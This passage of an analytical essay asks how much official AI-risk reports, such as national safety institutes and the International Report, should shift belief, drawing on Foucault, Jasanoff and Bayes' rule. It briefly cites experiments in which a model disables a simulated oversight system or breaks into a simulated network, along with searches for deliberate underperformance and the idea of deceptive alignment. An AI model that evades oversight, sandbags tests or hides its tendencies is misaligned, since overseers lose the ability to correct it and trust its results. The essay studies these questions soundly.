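None of these experiments isolates the effect of official status. Even the climate message cited scientists, not the IPCC or any government. An experiment by Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closer. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including governments, scientists and AI companies, and rated how credible the information was. The published dataset contains their answers but no analysis.

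The experiment is probably too small to detect modest effects. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.10, the largest that the climate message had on personal beliefs, would require about 1,600 people per group. Zhang's experiment had about 106 per source, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.4. If governments turned out to be no more persuasive than companies in this sample, a small advantage could still exist. There is not yet good evidence that an official finding about AI risk changes what the public believes.

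## Whether official status is a reason to believe a risk claim

An experiment can measure whether people believe a risk claim more readily when experts or governments back it. It is harder to determine whether they should. Michel Foucault's work on truth and power explains a good deal about how a claim gains official standing, but we need a rule of probability to work out how much that standing should change anyone's mind.

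### Foucault on truth and power

Foucault said in the interview *Truth and Power* (1977) that truth is "a thing of this world". In his view, every society has a regime of truth, which includes the kinds of statement people accept, the procedures they use to tell true statements from false ones, and the status of those whose job is to say what counts as true.

Foucault used the word "truth" in an unusual sense, to mean the rules by which a society separates true from false and gives power to what it calls true, rather than facts waiting to be discovered. He offered this as a hypothesis. Governments can't decide how many flaws an AI model finds in a web browser, but they can help decide which ways of counting the flaws are respectable and what happens to the developer afterwards.

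He also explained that he had started with psychiatry rather than physics because he thought the links between physics and politics were very hard to trace, while psychiatry was a more "dubious" science with obvious ties to institutions and social control. AI evaluation is closer to psychiatry in this respect. Its methods are only a few years old, and in 2024 three government institutes tested one model on the same questions and got three different scores.

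### Five traits of official truth

Foucault listed five traits of what he called the "political economy" of truth in Western societies:

- Truth takes the form of scientific discourse and comes from the institutions that produce it.
- Economic and political life constantly demands it.
- It circulates widely through education and the media.
- A few large bodies, such as universities, the army and the media, control most of its production.
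- People fight over it politically.

Official work on AI risk has a recognisably scientific form, with human baselines, standard errors and long reference lists. The institutions involved fit Foucault's account less well. He put the university first, but companies supply much of the evidence on frontier models, and many researchers who worry about extreme risks built their own intellectual world outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

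One of those strengths is checking by outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and he is proposing a code of conduct that would require such checks. The sample is also so small that the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for research that governments use to judge catastrophic risks.

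Governments set up the institutes because they wanted answers, so they clearly wanted the truth. But the US centre's public reports were reportedly halted while officials still wanted the findings for themselves and had ordered a classified benchmark to get more of them.

Wide circulation is the worst fit, because the International Report runs to about 200 pages and few people outside government and research are likely to read it. Privately funded media may well reach more of the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Some videos in this wider effort cover fairly dry topics, such as how to measure the speed of AI progress.

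Foucault's description of control by a few large bodies fits frontier AI at least as well as it fit France in the 1970s. A handful of companies own the leading models, and the head of the NSA, part of the US Defense Department, decides which of them count as "covered". But these bodies don't act together. The UK institute publishes the kind of result that the American government withholds, and anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. Foucault also wrote that each society has its own regime, whereas the UN panel reports to 193 states that share no universities, army or press. Frontier AI looks more like several competing regimes than a single one.

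AI safety is politically contested. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have labelled AI safety campaigners "doomers". But many subjects are politically contested, from vaccines to nuclear power, so we learn little about AI in particular from the fact that it is too.

The traits describe how claims come to matter, and Foucault was most interested in discourses that he considered neither true nor false in themselves. A claim that a model broke into a simulated network is either true or false, so we can't use his account to decide whether to believe it.

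### Experts with political influence

Foucault contrasted the "universal" intellectual, such as Voltaire, who spoke to everyone in the name of justice, with the "specific" intellectual, who works in a laboratory, a hospital or a court and gains political influence through specialist knowledge. He saw the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the point of transition between them. Oppenheimer could speak about nuclear weapons because he had helped to build them, but the danger they posed concerned the whole human race. Foucault expected specific intellectuals, including computer experts, to play a growing political role.

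Bengio closely fits the description. His authority comes from decades of work on neural networks, and he now leads or co-leads both international reports. But unlike Oppenheimer, whose security clearance the American government revoked in 1954, Bengio has the support of the British government, which gave him a secretariat.

Someone who knows how to build a neural network may not know how a society will respond to it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, objects to treating technical experts as authorities on social questions they have not studied. Her objection has some force against a single scientist who comments on everything, but less against the UN panel, which has a journalist as co-chair.

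The staff of the UK institute may be a better example of the specific intellectual than Bengio. Few people know their names, and their influence rests on having tested models that outsiders could not. Foucault warned that political parties could manipulate such experts, but he also called it a "dangerous error" to discount them because they serve the interests of the state or of capital. He said they often do, and that this shows how important their position is. His argument therefore doesn't support rejecting a finding only because a government paid for it.

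### Knowledge and political order

In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004), a Harvard scholar of science and technology, uses "co-production" for the idea that people produce their knowledge of the world and their social order together. A society's institutions affect what its scientists study, and the results then change the institutions. She presents this as an alternative to the simpler views that nature alone or society alone determines what scientists conclude.

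Future Earth's *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’* gives the IPCC as an example. Governments created it to treat the climate as global rather than as a set of national climates. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain objected that counting every molecule of carbon the same made the methane from a poor farmer's rice field and the exhaust from a rich family's third car the same kind of problem. They wanted to separate "subsistence" from "luxury" emissions.

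Official bodies have begun to do something similar with AI. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, whether its developer meant it for hospitals or advertising. Poorer countries could raise Agarwal and Narain's objection, and the many questions about the "AI divide" at the UN suggest that some are already thinking of it.

The objection is about which differences should matter and doesn't dispute the measurements. A tonne of carbon dioxide traps the same heat no matter who emits it, and a model that writes working attack code in San Francisco also writes it in Nairobi. Co-production therefore explains why a body asks certain questions better than it explains the answers.

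Jasanoff (2022) argues in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* that facts used in policy become credible much as politics does, when experts respect diverse standpoints and combine differing opinions. The UN General Assembly applied this logic when it allowed no more than two members of its AI panel to share a nationality. Such rules make a report easier for governments to accept, but they make it more accurate only when members know things the others don't. For example, Canadian testers in the network of AI safety institutes noticed that a question about copyright was invalid under Canadian law.

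### A study of the AI safety community

Ahmed became interested in AI safety researchers in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to people who worked on AI risk. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the community was already tight-knit and well placed to have influence, and that she wanted to see what effect the money would have. Some of it paid for computer science professors to take a term off from teaching. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, but the community kept growing.

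In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself by analysing four of its activities: community building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future; and research into threats to humanity's survival.

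In this account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, discusses AI on web forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep entering debates about AI from several kinds of institution.

The study describes one community, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel ones in depth. It therefore can't establish that AI safety researchers are more insular than, say, researchers on AI ethics, who emphasise present harms such as discrimination. It also doesn't test whether the safety community is right about AI. Ahmed and colleagues write that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, which is not the same as rejecting them.

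Some of these practices have reached the official reports. The 2026 edition of the International Report includes forecasts of AI progress, and like the UN panel's report, it relies on laboratory experiments to describe loss of control. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological paper presented in August 2026, examines how such experiments make speculative risks tangible, for example through "existence proofs". An experiment in which a model disables a simulated oversight system proves that this can happen, but doesn't establish how often it would happen in ordinary use.

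### Too alarming or too mild?

Some critics think official reports lend the state's authority to the worries of one well-funded community. Almost a year before the first institute opened, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI.

According to this argument, an official report can make donors' priorities look like the state of the science without any conspiracy. Donors pay for fellowships and research on extreme risks, so more people study those risks and more papers appear. When a government looks for advisers to write a report, many of the qualified candidates have this background. The advisers then review the literature and find plenty of work on extreme risks, some of it by people they know.

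There is some evidence for the early steps. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropists also fund journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She fears that newcomers will mistake the AI safety community's views for the consensus of the field.

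A fifth is a lot for a small field, but it is still a minority. The argument also applies more to which subjects researchers choose than to what they find, since a grant can pay for an experiment without determining how the model behaves in it. The basic worry also predates the funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

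Other critics think the reports are too mild because they suit industry and governments. This could happen without direct censorship, since an institute needs access from companies and money from a government, and its staff can guess which conclusions would endanger either. Researchers may also have softened their work before it reached an institute. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Naming power*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. Metcalf recalled that reviewers at other venues had told some contributors to their special issue, more or less, not to name power. If so, a report that accurately summarised the published literature would have the same gap.

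Authors often think reviewers treated them unfairly, so this recollection is fairly weak evidence. Changes of mandate are stronger evidence because governments have openly removed subjects such as bias. Both criticisms can also be right about the same report, which might give too much weight to loss of control and too little to the power of AI companies.

### Why a bad origin doesn't make a claim false

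Both criticisms are about where claims come from. Judging a claim true or false by its origin alone is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

In 1941 Adolf Hitler's chancellery helped pay for an institute in Jena to study the dangers of tobacco, which the Nazi regime opposed partly on racial grounds. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a study, supported by the institute, that linked smoking to lung cancer. The link was real, although the regime's motives were terrible. Doll and Hill's 1950 study supported the same conclusion with new evidence from a very different country.

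By the same reasoning, effective altruist funding doesn't invalidate an experiment in which a model disabled its oversight. If US officials wanted to embarrass DeepSeek, that would not prove that its model was as capable as the American ones.

The origin of a statement can still affect its strength as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A red car may have just gone past, but the speaker's word is no longer a reason to think so, because the speaker would have said "red" whatever the colour was.

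Likewise, an official body's warning is not evidence of a risk if the body would have been just as likely to issue it even if there were no risk.

### The test in numbers

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let R mean that the risk is real and W that the body issues a warning. The probability of the risk after the warning is

P(R | W) = P(W | R) × P(R) / [P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | not R) × P(not R)].

The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no actual institute. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 30% that the risk is real. A body would issue a warning with a probability of 0.8 if it is real and 0.4 if it isn't. The warning raises the reader's belief to

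0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

If a more careful body would issue a false warning with a probability of only 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.275, or about 87%. Both bodies detect real risks equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the more careful body's lower rate of false alarms.

When a body is free to speak, its silence is also some evidence about a risk. The table adds three more imaginary bodies: one that warns too easily, one that governments or companies have made reluctant to warn, and one that officials have barred from publishing.

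| Imaginary body | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40% | 5% |
| Moderately careful | 0.80 | 0.40 | 46% | 13% |
| Very careful | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87% | 8% |
| Reluctant | 0.30 | 0.01 | 93% | 23% |
| Barred from publishing | 0 | 0 | No warning possible | 30% |

Critics who think an institute is alarmist should therefore discount its warnings but take its reassurances seriously. Those who think it is under pressure to stay quiet should be especially worried when it does issue a warning, and should take little comfort from its silence. A critic in either group who dismisses everything the institute publishes ignores useful evidence.

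If officials bar a body from publishing, regardless of what it finds, the reader's belief stays at 30% when the body is silent. An outsider wondering what the US centre has learned about American models since June 2026 is in roughly this position, but can't tell exactly what the reported instruction covers. If there were an even chance that it applied to a given model, silence from the very careful body would lower belief from 30% to about 21%. The decision to impose a bar may also be some evidence of danger, even without test results, because officials reportedly acted out of fear of what advanced models could do.

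Bayes' rule also limits how researchers can interpret tests. Navaie writes that when a model appears to pass a safety test, this "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which the model hides its real tendencies. That can be true in particular cases, such as when the model's written reasoning mentions the test. But a reader's belief before a test must equal the average of the possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If failing the test would raise the probability of danger, passing it must lower that probability at least a little, so researchers who treat both results as signs of danger learn nothing from the test.

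Readers who start with different estimates of how likely a risk claim is to be true can reasonably still disagree after an official warning. Someone who started at 5% would rise to only 46% after a warning from the very careful body.

### What makes a body's word informative

Nobody can look up an institute's rate of false alarms, but some features of a body make a low rate more likely.

One reason to believe an official risk claim is that the institute has seen the evidence directly. When the UK institute reports that a model broke into a simulated network, its staff watched the attempt and have the records, so they are unlikely to be reporting a break-in that never happened. Its directors' letter to the prime minister, which warned that AI abilities could outpace human control, is harder to assess. People who choose to work at such an institute were probably more worried than average before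 they arrived, so they might have written a similar letter even if the danger were smaller. But they have also seen results that nobody else has, which counts in the letter's favor.

A body is also more credible when it publishes findings that its critics would not expect. An alarmist institute would not have announced that it had searched 2,700 test records for deliberate underperformance and found none. The US centre's finding that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run on most benchmarks makes the centre more credible for the same reason.

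Letting opponents object before publication further reduces the rate of false alarms. The International Report had well-known sceptics among its writers and senior advisers. Warnings in the IPCC's summaries are like those from the reluctant body in the table, because Saudi Arabia has agreed to them word by word after looking hard for reasons to remove them.

If an institute promised before testing to publish every result, readers could learn something from the absence of a report. The US centre took a step in this direction by choosing its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation in advance, but readers also need to know that it would have published the evaluation if the results had been the opposite. An institute that made this promise could still keep dangerous details secret, as long as it told the public that a test had taken place and roughly what the result was.

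Agreement between bodies is stronger evidence when each has judged the claim for itself. According to Goldman, a second expert can do this by gathering evidence independently, or by examining the first expert's reasons and looking for objections that the first one missed. The British and American institutes gathered evidence independently when they separately measured how far open-weight models trailed the leading models. Agreement adds nothing when it comes from what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who is just as likely to repeat a claim whether it is true or false.

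Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent does not hold in general, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence in at least one way. If the follower is good at choosing whom to trust, the choice to follow a leader is some evidence that the leader is reliable. Bayes' rule can accommodate this, because such a follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right. So if the British government is good at picking scientists, its choice of Bengio as chair could count in the report's favour.

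A reader can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If someone has already formed a belief from the main experiments on loss of control, a synthesis of those experiments adds only the judgement of the people who weighed them.

The best evidence of a low false-alarm rate would be a long record, and the AI bodies are too young to have one. If an institute had examined ten supposed risks that turned out not to exist, and had issued no warning about any of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% by the Wilson formula. At that rate, and with the same 0.8 chance of detecting a real risk, a warning would raise belief from 30% to only 55%. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the institute would need to examine 73 such cases without a false alarm.

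An institute could build a record like that fairly quickly for claims about software flaws, because programmers can confirm or refute them within days. Claims about loss of control would take far longer to resolve.
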